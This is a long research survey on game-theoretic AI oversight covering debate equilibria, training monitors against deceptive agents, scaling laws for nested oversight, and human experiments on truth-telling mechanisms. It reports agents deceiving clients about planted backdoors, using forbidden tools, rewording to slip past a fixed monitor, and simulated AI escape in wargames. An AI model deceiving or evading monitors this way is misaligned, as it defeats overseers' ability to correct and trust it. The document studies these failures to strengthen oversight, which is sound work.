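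He recognised that the honest equilibrium might not be the only one. If every statement has some false objection that would convince the judge, each player can gain 1 point while making the other lose 2, much as in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A player who distrusts the opponent may then concede early to avoid further losses.

Shah replied that the unusual payoffs weren't needed. If the judge just picks a winner at the end, and every chain of objections ends before the debate does, an honest first player wins because they can refute every false objection and always have the last word. The second player may still say anything that might work, but the first player's answer is usable. If the chains aren't guaranteed to end, a dishonest player never runs out of replies either, and honesty is only one of several equilibria.

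A lie can also survive under the new payoffs. Suppose the first player lies and the second player has an honest defeater. If the first player would find a false but convincing reply with probability *r*, using the defeater earns the second player 1 − 2*r* on average. The second player therefore concedes when *r* is above one half, and the lie stands. Demski accepted this as a serious problem.

Shah then claimed more generally that if every argument has a convincing reply, no scoring rule that relies on the judge can make honesty the only equilibrium. The players can see only that each statement will get a convincing reply, so nothing in the game distinguishes honest statements from dishonest ones. The chain without a human check has the same symmetry, since swapping its two reports leaves the payoffs unchanged.

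Even if the honest argument ends, the opponent may try to draw the debate into one that doesn't. In an example of Demski's, the first player proves that 2 + 2 = 4 in three small steps. The second player ignores those steps and argues that 2 + 2 must be 5 because 2 + 3 is 6, which it can defend with another false sum. The first player can chase these claims forever without reaching one that the judge can check. Shah preferred rules that require each player to challenge specific parts of the other's argument. If players could still steer the debate into their own endless arguments, the judge could explore both arguments in parallel with about twice the work.

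By the end of the exchange, Demski had added a note to his post conceding that he had given little reason to prefer payoffs that aren't zero-sum. If a liar can argue forever, the judge can't recognise the honest equilibrium under either kind of payoff, and if a liar can't, zero-sum payoffs may be enough. He still hoped that convincing lies, even if they always exist, would be harder to find than honest defeaters. But he acknowledged that this is a claim about training rather than equilibrium, and that spelling it out had lowered his confidence in debate.

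Shah conceded a different point. He had argued that Demski's assumptions imply a form of *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that correct answers can be broken into smaller claims that a human can verify. Demski's counterexample was the question of what Plato ate for lunch two days before meeting Socrates. The true answer might be fish, but no argument available today could establish it. Having a defeater for every bad argument doesn't guarantee a convincing argument for every true answer, so it can support soundness without completeness.

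### An agent, a monitor and a verifier

In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply subgame perfection to a short chain and train language models on it. They are a different team from the one that designed the sensitivity protocol. They address the problem that people usually reward an AI agent for the visible result without reading the full record of what it did, so the agent can benefit from actions nobody sees.

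Their game has two players and a fixed rule:

1. The *agent* does a task, leaving a record τ of all its actions. An evaluator sees only part of the record, *o*, and gives the reward *R*<sub>obs</sub>(*o*).
2. The *monitor* reads the whole record and writes a critique *k*, which either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none.
3. The *verifier*, which is not a player, scores the critique with a number *V*(τ, *o*, *k*).

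The monitor's payoff is *V*, and the agent's is *R*<sub>obs</sub> − λ*V*, where λ sets the size of the penalty. The monitor can't affect *R*<sub>obs</sub>, so once the agent has acted, the monitor does best by minimizing the agent's payoff.

In a *Subgame-Perfect Oversight Equilibrium*, the monitor writes a critique with the highest possible score after every record, including those the agent never produces, and the agent does as well as it can against this monitor. The first condition rules out a careless monitor, just as subgame perfection ruled out Bob's careless plan in the sum game.

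Such an equilibrium can be shown to exist by backward induction. If there are finitely many possible critiques, then for each record at least one has the highest score, and the monitor can choose it without randomising. With the monitor's choices fixed, the agent faces a decision problem with finitely many states, actions and steps, so it has a best strategy too.

The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee honesty, since the verifier might reward false accusations. Li and colleagues define a perfect verifier, which gives *c* for correctly exposing a deception, 0 for correctly reporting that there is none, and −*c* for anything else. They call an equilibrium *faithful* if the agent never deceives and the monitor would correctly judge every record.

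Whether honesty pays also depends on the penalty. Let Δ(π) be the difference between how well a policy π appears to perform and how well it really performs, on average. Suppose some honest policy π* is among the best in true performance. With a perfect verifier *V**, every equilibrium is faithful if, for every dishonest policy π,

λ E<sub>π</sub>[max<sub>*k*</sub> *V**(τ, *o*, *k*)] > Δ(π) − Δ(π*).

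The left side is the average penalty for deception, and the right side is the dishonest policy's advantage from misleading the evaluator. For example, suppose an agent deceives in one task out of ten, each deception makes its work look 0.5 better than it is, and the evaluator judges the honest policy correctly. The advantage is then 0.05 and the average penalty is 0.1λ*c*, so λ*c* has to be above 0.5.

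### How wrong the verifier may be

Let ε be the largest difference, over all possible records and critiques, between the verifier's average score and the perfect score. If ε is below *c*/2, the monitor still has a reason to write correct critiques. Under perfect scoring, a correct critique beats an incorrect one by at least *c*. The verifier's error can lower the first score by ε and raise the second by ε, which leaves an advantage of at least

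*c* − 2ε > 0.

The margin between a correct report and a false one is smallest when the agent has been honest. With *c* = 1 and ε = 0.4, a correct report of no deception scores at least −0.4 and a false accusation at most −0.6. With ε = 0.6, the false accusation could score higher. For the agent to stay honest too, the penalty for deception must exceed the agent's advantage from it, even after allowing for ε.

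Li and colleagues estimated the error of six verifier designs. As a fraction of *c*, the estimated error is twice the larger of two rates: how often the verifier rejects valid critiques and how often it approves false ones. The limit of one half therefore corresponds to an error rate of 25%. Four designs were within the limit, and the agents trained with them used a forbidden tool in less than 0.5% of episodes. The other two designs far exceeded the limit, and their agents used the tool in more than 99.8% of episodes.

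This pattern fits the theorem but doesn't confirm its condition, because the theorem limits the error on the worst possible record and the experiment measured average rates. A verifier that is wrong on 5% of critiques might be wrong every time about one kind of deception. For that kind, ε would be 2*c*, and an agent in training could learn to use that deception.

The practical scoring also differs from the theorem's. To limit invented accusations, it requires the monitor to quote the behaviour and the evidence word for word, and a program checks that the quotations appear in the record. A language model then decides whether the evidence supports the accusation. If the model finds the accusation inconclusive, the monitor scores 0, the same as for a correct report of no deception. The monitor therefore has no strict incentive to prefer the correct report in such cases, although an inconclusive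 accusation carries no penalty for the agent.

### Training agents against a monitor

Solving the game exactly is impossible when the monitor can write free text, so Li and colleagues alternate between updating the monitor several times with the agent held fixed and updating the agent once with the monitor held fixed. They use the more frequently updated monitor in place of the best reply that backward induction would compute. They prove that an idealised version converges to the equilibrium, but the proof assumes, among other things, that the training dynamics have a single stable end point. They call convergence in practice an open problem.

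They tested the method on three tasks:

- In a role-playing task, the agent has a private log of something it did wrong, such as leaving backdoors in a client's code, and the client asks why the website was hacked.
- In a question-answering task, the agent can search the web or use an unauthorised lookup that reveals the correct answer. The reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.
- In a shopping task, the agent has to buy a suitable product and has access to two forbidden tools that make this easier.

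The agents were language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. There were five baselines. The first trained the agent on the task reward alone, and the second added general safety training. The third used a fixed monitor that gave only a verdict, and the fourth trained the agent to monitor its own reasoning. The fifth used the same written critiques and verifier as the full method but never updated the monitor. The table gives the results for the largest agent, Qwen3-8B, in percent.

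| Training | Deception in role-play | Use of forbidden lookup | Correct answers without lookup | Purchases without forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 69.0 | 0.1 | 33.2 | 0.0 |
| task reward only | 30.9 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| added safety training | 18.1 | 99.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| fixed monitor, verdicts | 80.1 | 37.0 | 35.1 | 76.6 |
| self-monitoring | 73.7 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 0.0 |
| fixed monitor, critiques | 96.6 | 24.8 | 37.6 | 80.5 |
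| trained monitor | 7.2 | 0.0 | 47.4 | 85.9 |
| trained monitor, smaller model | 5.6 | 0.0 | 47.8 | 85.2 |

The most informative comparison is between the fixed and trained monitors that write critiques, because they differ only in whether the monitor is updated. With updates, deception in role-play fell from 96.6% to 7.2%, and the agent stopped using the forbidden lookup, which it had learned to use before this stage of training. Training against a fixed monitor that gave verdicts reduced deception at first, but deception then rose sharply as the agent found wordings that the monitor missed. Some agents admitted a mistake but presented a malicious act as an accident. The equilibrium's first condition excludes this kind of failure, since a fixed monitor has no good reply to unfamiliar behaviour.

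On average across the three agents, the method reduced role-play deception by 26.0 percentage points more than each agent's best baseline. Its lead in successful purchases averaged 39.8 points but was only 5.4 for Qwen3-8B, for which the fixed monitor did nearly as well. Li and colleagues also write that training for the task alone pushes deception to nearly 100% in all tasks, but in their role-play results the rate for Qwen3-8B more than halved.

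These results don't show that the models reached an equilibrium. Training might only have made the monitor better, and a faithful equilibrium would have no deception, whereas between 6% and 9% remained in role-play. Measuring the distance from equilibrium would require freezing the monitor and training new agents to get past it.

In the last row of the table, a monitor with 3 billion parameters supervises the agent with 8 billion. Li and colleagues present this as evidence that weaker systems can oversee stronger ones. But the verifier in this test was Qwen3-8B, the model the agent started from, so the final check was not weaker than the agent. Better evidence for the claim comes from their comparison of verifier designs, where versions with 4 billion parameters also kept unauthorised use below 0.5%.

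### Success rates along a chain

An equilibrium analysis asks what each overseer has reason to do. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, ask how often each one succeeds. They treat a single level of oversight as a contest between a *Guard*, who oversees, and a stronger *Houdini*, who tries to escape oversight. Each side has a rating on the Elo scale used in chess, and the Guard wins with probability

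*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>),

where *E*<sub>G</sub> and *E*<sub>H</sub> are their ratings in that particular game. A player rated 400 points higher wins about ten games out of eleven.

Ratings in a game also depend on general ability, which Engels and colleagues measure by a system's rating on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing AI models. In their model, the game rating stays at a constant low level until general ability reaches a threshold, then rises linearly with ability until it levels off.

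In *nested oversight*, a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a still stronger one. With *n* levels, each level covers one *n*th of the total gap in general ability. Every level has to succeed, so the probability of overall success is the product

*p*<sub>1</sub> × *p*<sub>2</sub> × … × *p*<sub>*n*</sub>.

Adding levels makes each contest easier but creates more opportunities to fail. Suppose both sides gain one point in the game for every point of general ability, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. If the total gap in ability is also 400 points, one level succeeds 50% of the time, two levels 57.7%, three 55.7% and four 52.0%, so two is best. If Houdini instead has the advantage when the players are equally able, a single level appears to be best.

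Engels and colleagues estimated ratings from contests between language models in four games. They then calculated the success rate for a 400-point gap in general ability, using the best number of levels for each game.

| Game | Guard's task | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | five villagers identify a hidden opponent | 13.5% |
| Debate | a judge picks the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | an auditor finds malicious code | 10.0% |
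| Wargames | a monitor stops a simulated AI from escaping | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is less than two points above chance, since a judge who guesses is right half the time, though it is much higher than the figures for the other games. As the gap grows, the estimate for debate settles near 50%, while success in the other games generally keeps falling. In debate, the judge's rating improved with general ability while the debaters' ratings hardly changed, which is encouraging. In Backdoor Code, the attackers improved faster than the auditors. Stronger models wrote working backdoors more often, but those backdoors weren't harder to detect.

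These percentages depend on conditions that a real chain might not meet. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are far behind current systems, and they deceived because a prompt told them to. Engels and colleagues tested only single levels and multiplied the results, which assumes that success at one level is independent of success at the others. If each of ten levels succeeds 90% of the time and the levels are independent, the whole chain succeeds 35% of the time. Without independence, the figure could be anything from 0%, if a different level fails each time, to 90%, if all ten always fail together.

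The percentages describe how the models played under particular prompts, so even accurate ones would not be an equilibrium prediction. Training against a specific opponent could change both sides' strategies. The calculation also leaves out incentives, because no overseer in it chooses a report with the next overseer's report in mind. In the chain with a reliable human check, every overseer is honest in equilibrium, whether there are two or ten. If there is no such check, either all the overseers lie or none do in any equilibrium where they don't randomise, so multiplying separate success rates would give the wrong estimate of the risk.

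## Experiments with people on truth-telling mechanisms

In the chain that ends in a human check, each extra overseer adds a round of elimination. Economists have tested how far people follow this kind of reasoning, using mechanisms meant to make players report what they know or choose what a designer wants. The players were mostly students playing for money.

### Many small choices and a small fine

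In 1992 Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima proposed a mechanism that can bring about almost any result a designer wants, at least approximately, through elimination of strictly dominated strategies. It splits each player's report into many pieces that each have little effect on the result, and fines whoever departs first from the desired report.

Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, used a version with ten pieces. Two players each submit a list of ten choices, *a* or *b*, without seeing the other's. For each place in the list, they each earn 10 points if both chose *a*, 20 if both chose *b*, and nothing if they differ. The designer wants ten *a*'s from both. The player whose first *b* comes earlier in the list pays a fine of 50, and both pay if their first *b*'s come at the same place. We can think of *a* as the truth and *b* as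 a lie that both players would prefer to tell.

Suppose a player plans to start with *b* and considers changing that one choice to *a*.

- If the opponent starts with *b*, the change loses 20 points but saves the fine of 50.
- If the opponent starts with *a*, the change gains 10 points and can't increase the fine.

Every list that starts with *b* is therefore strictly dominated. Once both players rule these lists out, the same argument applies to the second choice, then the third, and after ten rounds only the list with ten *a*'s is left.

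The fine only has to be larger than the payoff from one matching pair of *b*'s, which is 20 points here. If the same total were split into 100 pieces, any fine above 2 points would be enough, but the elimination would take 100 rounds.

Jacob Glazer and Motty Perry turned this into a sequential game. The players take turns adding one choice to their lists and see everything chosen so far. Whoever chose *b* last pays the fine. Backward induction starts with the second player's tenth choice. Choosing *b* there always brings the fine of 50 and earns at most 20, so the second player chooses *a*. The first player foresees this and also chooses *a* in the tenth place, and the argument continues back through all 20 moves. Glazer and Perry thought people would find this version easier to understand, and Glazer and Rubinstein's result on game trees also suggests this.

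In the experiments on these two mechanisms, the experimenters had decided the right choice in advance, so the players had no fact to report. A designer who doesn't know the truth would also need a way to tell which report is untrue. The experiments therefore test whether people follow the chain of reasoning, but not whether the mechanisms can reveal a fact the designer doesn't know.

### Three or four steps

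Jacob Glazer and Robert Rosenthal doubted that people would follow iterated dominance. They considered a game like the one above, in which the designer wants the result that is worse for both players. The players earn 100 points apiece if they each choose ten *a*'s, but 150 apiece if they each choose ten *b*'s, even after both pay the fine. Glazer and Rosenthal expected players to choose the obviously attractive *b*'s. Abreu and Matsushima replied that their "gut instinct" was that the mechanism would do reasonably well. The two sides also disagreed about adding pieces, which makes a given fine more effective in theory but lengthens the reasoning.

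Sefton and Yavaş (1996), in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms*, tested these mechanisms on 90 people at Pennsylvania State University. Each player submitted a list of choices between red and blue, and the designer wanted blue. Before the fine, each player earned 480 points if both lists were all red and 240 if both were all blue. The fine was 90 points. Three groups of 30 played with lists of four, eight and twelve choices respectively. Everyone played 14 paid rounds, each against a new opponent.

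With eight or twelve pieces, iterated dominance predicts an all-blue list, but only about one list in thirty was all blue in the last seven rounds of play. At either length, players typically chose blue three or four times and then red for the rest. Sefton and Yavaş conclude that people carry out at most about four rounds of elimination.

The results from the group with four pieces cast doubt on this count. A matching pair of reds was worth 120 points there, more than the fine, so starting with red was not dominated, and a player did best by copying the opponent's list. Yet these players also chose blue, and in the last round 29 of the 30 lists were all blue. So some of the blue choices in the longer games may have been a simple response to the fine, not the result of three or four steps of reasoning. Sefton and Yavaş raise this doubt about the first blue choice, and it seems to apply to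 the later ones too.

In a second experiment, with 90 new players and a fine of 160, all blue was the better result for both players, but red was safer for a player unsure of the opponent. With twelve pieces, 38% of the lists were all blue. With eight pieces, 11 of 30 players submitted an all-blue list in the first round, and none did in the last. The mechanism worked better when it led players towards something they wanted, but the prediction still failed in most cases.

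Abreu and Matsushima had suggested that a designer could explain the reasoning to the players. Sefton and Yavaş left the explanation out, partly because players who heard it might do what they thought the experimenter wanted. They add that an explanation would help only players who believed it had also convinced their opponents.

### The sequential version does no better

Katok and colleagues compared the two mechanisms, with 86 people playing the simultaneous version and 88 playing the sequential one. Each person played three practice rounds and 14 paid rounds.

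| | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted outcome, first paid round | 0% | 7% |
| Predicted outcome, last round | 30% | 18% |
| Predicted outcome, all paid rounds | 15% | 10% |
| Undominated play, all paid rounds | 95% | 98% |

The last row counts lists that don't start with *b* in the simultaneous version, and second players' lists that don't end with *b* in the sequential one. Random choices would pass either test about half the time, so nearly everyone understood the first step. In the early rounds, players in both versions chose *a* three or four times on average, at the start of the list in the simultaneous game and at the end in the sequential one. They chose it more often with practice.

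The sequential version did slightly worse on most measures, but results varied so much between groups using the same mechanism that the gap could easily be due to chance. Under the simultaneous version, one group never reached the predicted outcome and another reached it in 37% of games. The experiment therefore doesn't show that simultaneous play is better, but it also doesn't support the idea that a game tree makes the reasoning easier.

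A game matches the prediction only if both players choose *a* all ten times, which is a stricter test than counting individual lists. If players chose independently, a match in 15% of games would mean that nearly 40% of players submitted the predicted list.

Players who stop early may be acting rationally, given how their opponents play. Suppose the opponent in the simultaneous game chooses *a* four times and then *b* six times. A player who submits ten *a*'s matches only the first four choices and earns 40 points. A player who switches to *b* one place after the opponent earns 40 points for four matching *a*'s and 100 for five matching *b*'s, and avoids the fine. The best reply is to reason one step further than the opponent. If everyone learns to do this, play moves towards the prediction one step at a time, which fits the slow improvement that Katok and colleagues observed.

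Experiments with other games have found similar results. Miguel Costa-Gomes and colleagues found that people mostly play as predicted when a payoff table can be solved with one or two rounds of eliminating dominated strategies, and much less often when it takes three. In the centipede game, people usually continue instead of stopping immediately, though they stop earlier with practice. In bargaining games with alternating offers, Glenn Harrison and Kevin McCabe found that, for some payoffs, people played closer to the backward induction prediction if they first gained experience with the later stages. This resembles training a chain of overseers one level at a time, starting from the human check.

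### Doubts about the other player

The mechanisms of Moore and Repullo (1988) need far fewer steps. They can implement almost any rule in at most three stages, so people who can reason through three or four steps should be able to solve them. Aghion and colleagues chose a mechanism of this kind for that reason in a 2018 experiment with 348 students in Melbourne.

A buyer and a seller trade a good worth either 70 or 20 points to the buyer, with equal probability. In the basic treatment, both know the value. The game resembles the earlier example with values of 14 and 10, except that the seller can also challenge a high announcement.

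1. The buyer announces 70 or 20. Without a challenge, the buyer pays half the announced value.
2. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 25 and receives an offer to buy the good at a new price, 75 after a high announcement and 25 after a low one.
3. If the buyer accepts, the seller receives the new price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, there is no trade and the seller also pays 25.

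When the good is worth 70, an honest buyer earns 70 − 35 = 35. A lying buyer earns 60 if the seller accepts the lie, but only 70 − 25 − 25 = 20 after a challenge. As in the earlier example, the buyer is honest in the only subgame perfect equilibrium.

The later stages went almost exactly as predicted. Sellers challenged 93.4% of lies and only 4.1% of truthful high announcements, and buyers whose lies were challenged accepted the new offer more than 90% of the time. Buyers with a high-value good still lied 30.8% of the time, even though at these rates a buyer earned about 33 points on average by being honest and about 23 by lying.

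Aghion and colleagues traced most of these lies to a fear that sellers would challenge the truth. An honest buyer who faces a challenge does best to refuse the offer and lose 25 points, while a liar can count on at least 20. If *p* is the probability that the seller challenges a truthful announcement, honesty earns

35(1 − *p*) − 25*p* = 35 − 60*p*.

If *p* is above one quarter, a buyer does better by lying, even when certain that the lie will be challenged. In a follow-up experiment with 90 people, Aghion and colleagues asked buyers for these probabilities and rewarded accurate answers. The payoffs below follow from the buyers' average beliefs and from what sellers actually did.

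| | Truth challenged | Lie challenged | Payoff from truth | Payoff from lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers' average belief | 30.4% | 58.7% | 16.8 | 36.5 |
| Sellers' actual behaviour | 9.1% | 85.0% | 29.5 | 26.0 |

Most buyers thought that lying would be profitable, and they thought so in 73% of the cases where they told the truth. Much of the honesty in this experiment therefore seems to come from a preference for honesty, so the rate of truth-telling alone would overstate the mechanism's effect.

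Experience didn't correct these beliefs, because buyers who always lie never find out what would happen if they were honest. About a quarter of the buyers lied in each of the last ten rounds and in at least 90% of all rounds. These buyers told nearly two thirds of all the lies. Their play can be a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which players' beliefs match everything they observe but can be wrong about situations they never reach.

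Aghion and colleagues tested whether the fear caused the lies by running another version in which sellers couldn't challenge a high announcement. Lying fell by about half, and to 7.1% among people who had already played ten rounds under a similar rule. This is good evidence for their explanation, although the simpler mechanism can't replace the original where both parties have to report something.

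Imperfect information increased lying, as the theory of slight doubts predicts. When each player's signal about the good's value was wrong 5% of the time, buyers with a high signal lied in 45.9% of cases. With a 10% error rate, they lied in 52.2%. A 1% error rate raised lying about as much as a 5% rate.

Expert chess players should find backward induction easier, but their play too may depend on what they expect of their opponents. Ignacio Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij found that experts in the centipede game were more likely to follow backward induction when they played other experts. Steven Levitt, John List and Sally Sadoff reached a contrary result, so the question is unsettled.

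### Retaliation

Aghion and colleagues chose payoffs to make revenge expensive. In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found that revenge can undermine these mechanisms. Buyers who had lied and faced a justified challenge sometimes refused the new offer in order to hurt the seller, even though they would have earned more by accepting it. This made sellers reluctant to challenge lies, and buyers earn more by lying when sellers don't challenge them.

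Their *Online Appendix for Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms* (2021) contains a model of this behaviour. A player with a grievance maximises

own payoff − *ψλ* × other player's payoff,

where *ψ* is the most the player would ever pay to destroy one unit of the other's payoff and *λ*, between 0 and 1, measures how badly treated the player feels. If the good is worth *v*, the new price is *p̂*, and the fines on the buyer and seller are *F*<sub>B</sub> and *F*<sub>S</sub>, a fully aggrieved buyer refuses the offer when

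*ψ* > (*v* − *p̂*) / (*p̂* + *F*<sub>B</sub> + *F*<sub>S</sub>).

The numerator is what refusing costs the buyer, and the denominator is what it costs the seller. With the payoffs in the Melbourne experiment, the limit is 45/75 = 0.6, so a buyer would refuse only if willing to pay 60 cents to take a dollar from the seller. Aghion and colleagues cite estimates of 17 to 46 cents from a related mechanism, which explains why they saw so little revenge.

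If both fines were 50 instead of 25, the limit would fall to 45/125 = 0.36, within the estimated range. The buyer has already paid the fine by this point, so a larger fine doesn't make refusing more costly for the buyer and only increases the seller's loss. Raising the fines to deter lies can therefore discourage challenges to those lies.

Fehr and colleagues prove that in any mechanism of this standard type whose intended price depends on the good's value, buyers will sometimes lie under some retaliatory preferences. They then use the same preferences to repair the mechanism. They change the payoffs so that sellers feel wronged exactly when they should challenge, because an angry seller may challenge a lie even when expecting the buyer to retaliate. They report that the new mechanism achieved high rates of truth-telling.

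### What carries over to debate

Retaliation has no separate effect in a zero-sum game. If a debater's own payoff is *u*, the opponent's is −*u*, and the formula for an aggrieved player becomes

*u* − *ψλ*(−*u*) = (1 + *ψλ*)*u*.

Because the debaters' payoffs are opposed, an angry debater ranks its options the same way as a calm one. The debaters also can't both gain by departing from the prediction, as the players can in Glazer and Rosenthal's game.

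If the judge is reliable, an honest Alice has no reason to fear a wrongful challenge in the sum game. She can have reason to fear one if the judge sometimes rejects correct steps. A fine for failed objections gives Bob a similar fear, and if he were as pessimistic as the Melbourne buyers, he might leave real errors unchallenged.

Chains of overseers are less protected, because the overseers' payoffs aren't opposed and a long chain needs more rounds of elimination than most of the students managed. Nothing in the experiments suggests that reporting in sequence would solve this.

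A win-or-lose debate, by contrast, requires only one round of elimination, and at least 95% of the play that Katok and colleagues measured was consistent with one round. This is limited evidence for the prediction of honest debate, because the students could find the dominated choice by comparing a few numbers and always earned at least 10 points more by avoiding it, and neither is true of debates in general.

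The Abreu–Matsushima mechanism also imposes its fine automatically, using a comparison of two lists that detects every departure. In a debate, a false claim goes unpunished unless the other debater finds the flaw and the judge recognises it. People in the experiments often failed to respond as predicted even when detection was certain, but the results can't show how well a debater would refute a lie.

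Students in the Abreu–Matsushima experiments played at most 14 paid games, while developers can train a debater on many thousands. Katok and colleagues saw play improve, which suggests that more practice would help, though Sefton and Yavaş found little sign of improvement in their first experiment. The Melbourne buyers who lied in every round had plenty of practice at the game but none at telling the truth. A debater that never tries honest play in training would be in the same position, however many games it played.

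## What trained debaters converge to

A solution concept could describe perfect reasoners correctly and still be wrong about trained debaters. The training algorithm samples a debater's behaviour and makes whatever earned a high reward more likely. The debater doesn't have to work out the solution of the game before it plays, as students in an experiment can try to do.

### Which strategies disappear

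The simplest model of learning by reward is the *replicator dynamic*, which comes from evolutionary biology. Imagine a large population of Alices, each with a fixed strategy, who debate a large population of Bobs. Strategies that earn more than the average become more common and the others become rarer. If strategies *a* and *a*′ have shares *x*<sub>*a*</sub> and *x*<sub>*a*′</sub> and currently earn *u*<sub>*a*</sub> and *u*<sub>*a*′</sub>, then

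d/d*t* ln(*x*<sub>*a*</sub> / *x*<sub>*a*′</sub>) = *u*<sub>*a*</sub> − *u*<sub>*a*′</sub>.

If *a* strictly dominates *a*′ in a finite game, the right side never falls below some positive number δ. The ratio of *a*′ to *a* then shrinks at least as fast as *e*<sup>−δ*t*</sup>, so *a*′ dies out. Ethan Akin proved this in 1980 for populations where every strategy is present at the start. Samuelson and Zhang extended the result in *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games* (1992) to a broad class of processes in which players imitate successful strategies.

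Learning can also carry out iterated elimination without any player reasoning about the others. Suppose that 99% of the population at each level starts out lying in the chain of three overseers who report at the same time on flawed work. Overseer 3 does better by being honest from the start, and half of its population is honest after 4.6 units of time. Until then, overseer 2 does better by lying, so its honest minority shrinks further and doesn't reach half until time 13.8. Overseer 1's population reaches half at 32.2.

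Each extra level slightly more than doubles the training time, so a chain of ten levels takes about 4,700 units. If the developer instead trains the levels one at a time, starting from the human check, each takes about 9 units to go from 99% lying to 99% honest, and all ten take fewer than 100. For trained debaters, the rounds of reasoning that most students failed to complete add training time, and the order of training determines how much.

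Weakly dominated strategies can survive. To see this in the sum game, combine Alice's two lies into one, and let Bob be either careful, which means he catches the lie, or careless, which means he misses it. Let *x* be the share of Alices who lie and *y* the share of Bobs who are careless. An honest Alice earns 2(1 − *y*) more than a liar, and a careful Bob earns 2*x* more than a careless one. The replicator dynamic gives

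d*x*/d*t* = −2*x*(1 − *x*)(1 − *y*),
d*y*/d*t* = −2*xy*(1 − *y*).

The share of lying Alices, *x*, and the share of careless Bobs, *y*, both fall, but *y* falls more slowly as lies become rare. The product *y*(1 − *x*) stays constant. If half the Alices lie and half the Bobs are careless at the start, the product is ¼, so a quarter of the Bobs are still careless once no Alices lie. If instead only 10% of the Alices lie at the start, 45% of the Bobs stay careless.

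The process reaches a Nash equilibrium in which Alice tells the truth, but it keeps a plan that both weak dominance and subgame perfection rule out.

### Refutations without practice

Once the Alices have stopped lying, the Bobs' rewards no longer depend on whether they can catch a lie, so later training may change that skill without anything correcting it. If Alice also gets a bonus of 0.5 for reporting 90, lying becomes profitable when more than 75% of the Bobs are careless. The Alices then lie again until the Bobs have relearned how to catch them. Irving and colleagues feared this cycle near an honest equilibrium.

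Whether the cycle occurs depends on how often a stray lie gives Bob some practice. *Evolutionary Dynamics and Backward Induction* (Hart, 1999) studies this with a separate population at each decision point of a game. In every period, one member of each population may switch to an action that currently earns more (selection) or to a random action (mutation). At decision points that play never reaches, all actions earn the same, so only mutation has any effect.

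In the simplified sum game, suppose there are *m* Alices and *m* Bobs, and mutations are so rare that at most one Alice lies at a time. While she lies, careless Bobs have a reason to become careful, and about half do before she returns to telling the truth. Between one lying Alice and the next, mutation makes only about one careful Bob careless, however many Bobs there are. On average, about 2/(*m* + 4) of the Bobs are careless, which is 14% for ten Bobs and 0.2% for a thousand.

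Longer games are harder because several skills can decay together. In one of Hart's examples, three players can move in turn, but backward induction has the first player end the game immediately. The second and third populations then drift. When fewer than a fifth of the second players would still choose correctly, the first players do better by continuing. By then, the third population may have drifted so far that the second players' correct action is no longer their best choice. With populations of fixed size, play can be in this wrong equilibrium for a substantial share of the time.

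A debate has the same structure. Whether Bob should raise an objection depends on how Alice would reply, and if Alice never lies, neither of them practises that exchange.

Hart proves that as mutations become rarer and populations grow, almost everyone plays the backward induction action almost all the time, even at points the game rarely reaches. The theorem requires a unique backward induction equilibrium. According to the abstract of Gorodeisky's *Evolutionary stability for large populations and backward induction* (2006), it also requires that the expected number of mutations per generation stay bounded away from zero.

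Cressman and Schlag (1998), in *The Dynamic (In)Stability of Backwards Induction*, are more pessimistic. They find that the replicator dynamic with rare mutations fully justifies backward induction only in games with two players, two actions at each point and at most three consecutive decisions. An earlier discussion paper by Schlag and Cressman describes a longer game in which some paths start close to the backward induction outcome, lead away from it and never return.

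These results don't transfer exactly to debate. Cressman and Schlag study games without coincidental ties, while a win-or-lose debate has many. Opposed payoffs help, because any Nash equilibrium of a debate gives each side the value of the game. But the hundred-round debate about primes is far longer than three decisions, and a developer usually trains one or two networks instead of a large population. Neither theorem gives a reason to expect Bob's refutations to stay effective.

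A developer could give Bob the practice directly by making Alice defend a false answer in some debates or by keeping old, dishonest versions of her as opponents. If Alice lies in one debate out of a hundred, a careful Bob earns 0.02 more per debate than a careless one. This incentive is small, but it remains when the current Alice becomes honest.

### Training as regret minimisation

Another approach studies two players who learn from a long series of debates against each other. After *T* debates, a player's average *regret* is how much more the player would have earned per debate by using the best single strategy throughout, given what the opponent did. Suppose Alice's average payoff was *v*, the two average regrets are *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, and *ā* and *b̄* are the random mixtures that use each strategy as often as the players did. By definition,

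*R*<sub>A</sub> = max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, *b̄*) − *v*,
*R*<sub>B</sub> = *v* − min<sub>*b*</sub> *u*(*ā*, *b*).

When we add the two lines, *v* cancels out:

max<sub>*a*</sub> *u*(*a*, *b̄*) − min<sub>*b*</sub> *u*(*ā*, *b*) = *R*<sub>A</sub> + *R*<sub>B</sub>.

The payoff *u*(*ā*, *b̄*) lies between the two terms on the left, so neither player could gain more than *R*<sub>A</sub> + *R*<sub>B</sub> by deviating from its own average strategy. If both regrets shrink to zero, the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

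Standard algorithms for keeping regret low take longer to run as the number of strategies grows. In a 2023 talk, *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization*, Hazan estimated that a debate has perhaps 2<sup>1000</sup> strategies and said that none of the algorithms in his book on the subject would work. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, instead use the AI system as an *oracle* that can find a good reply to everything the opponent has done so far. They are a different team from the designers of the two-stage mechanism.

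Even an oracle that always finds the exact best reply isn't enough in general. Suppose Alice hides an error in one of two steps, and Bob always checks the step where he has found more errors. Alice can predict his choice and use the other step. If the oracle adds random noise to the payoffs before it picks the best reply, she can no longer predict it. With *N* strategies, a known algorithm of this type keeps total regret to the order of

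√(*T* ln *N*),

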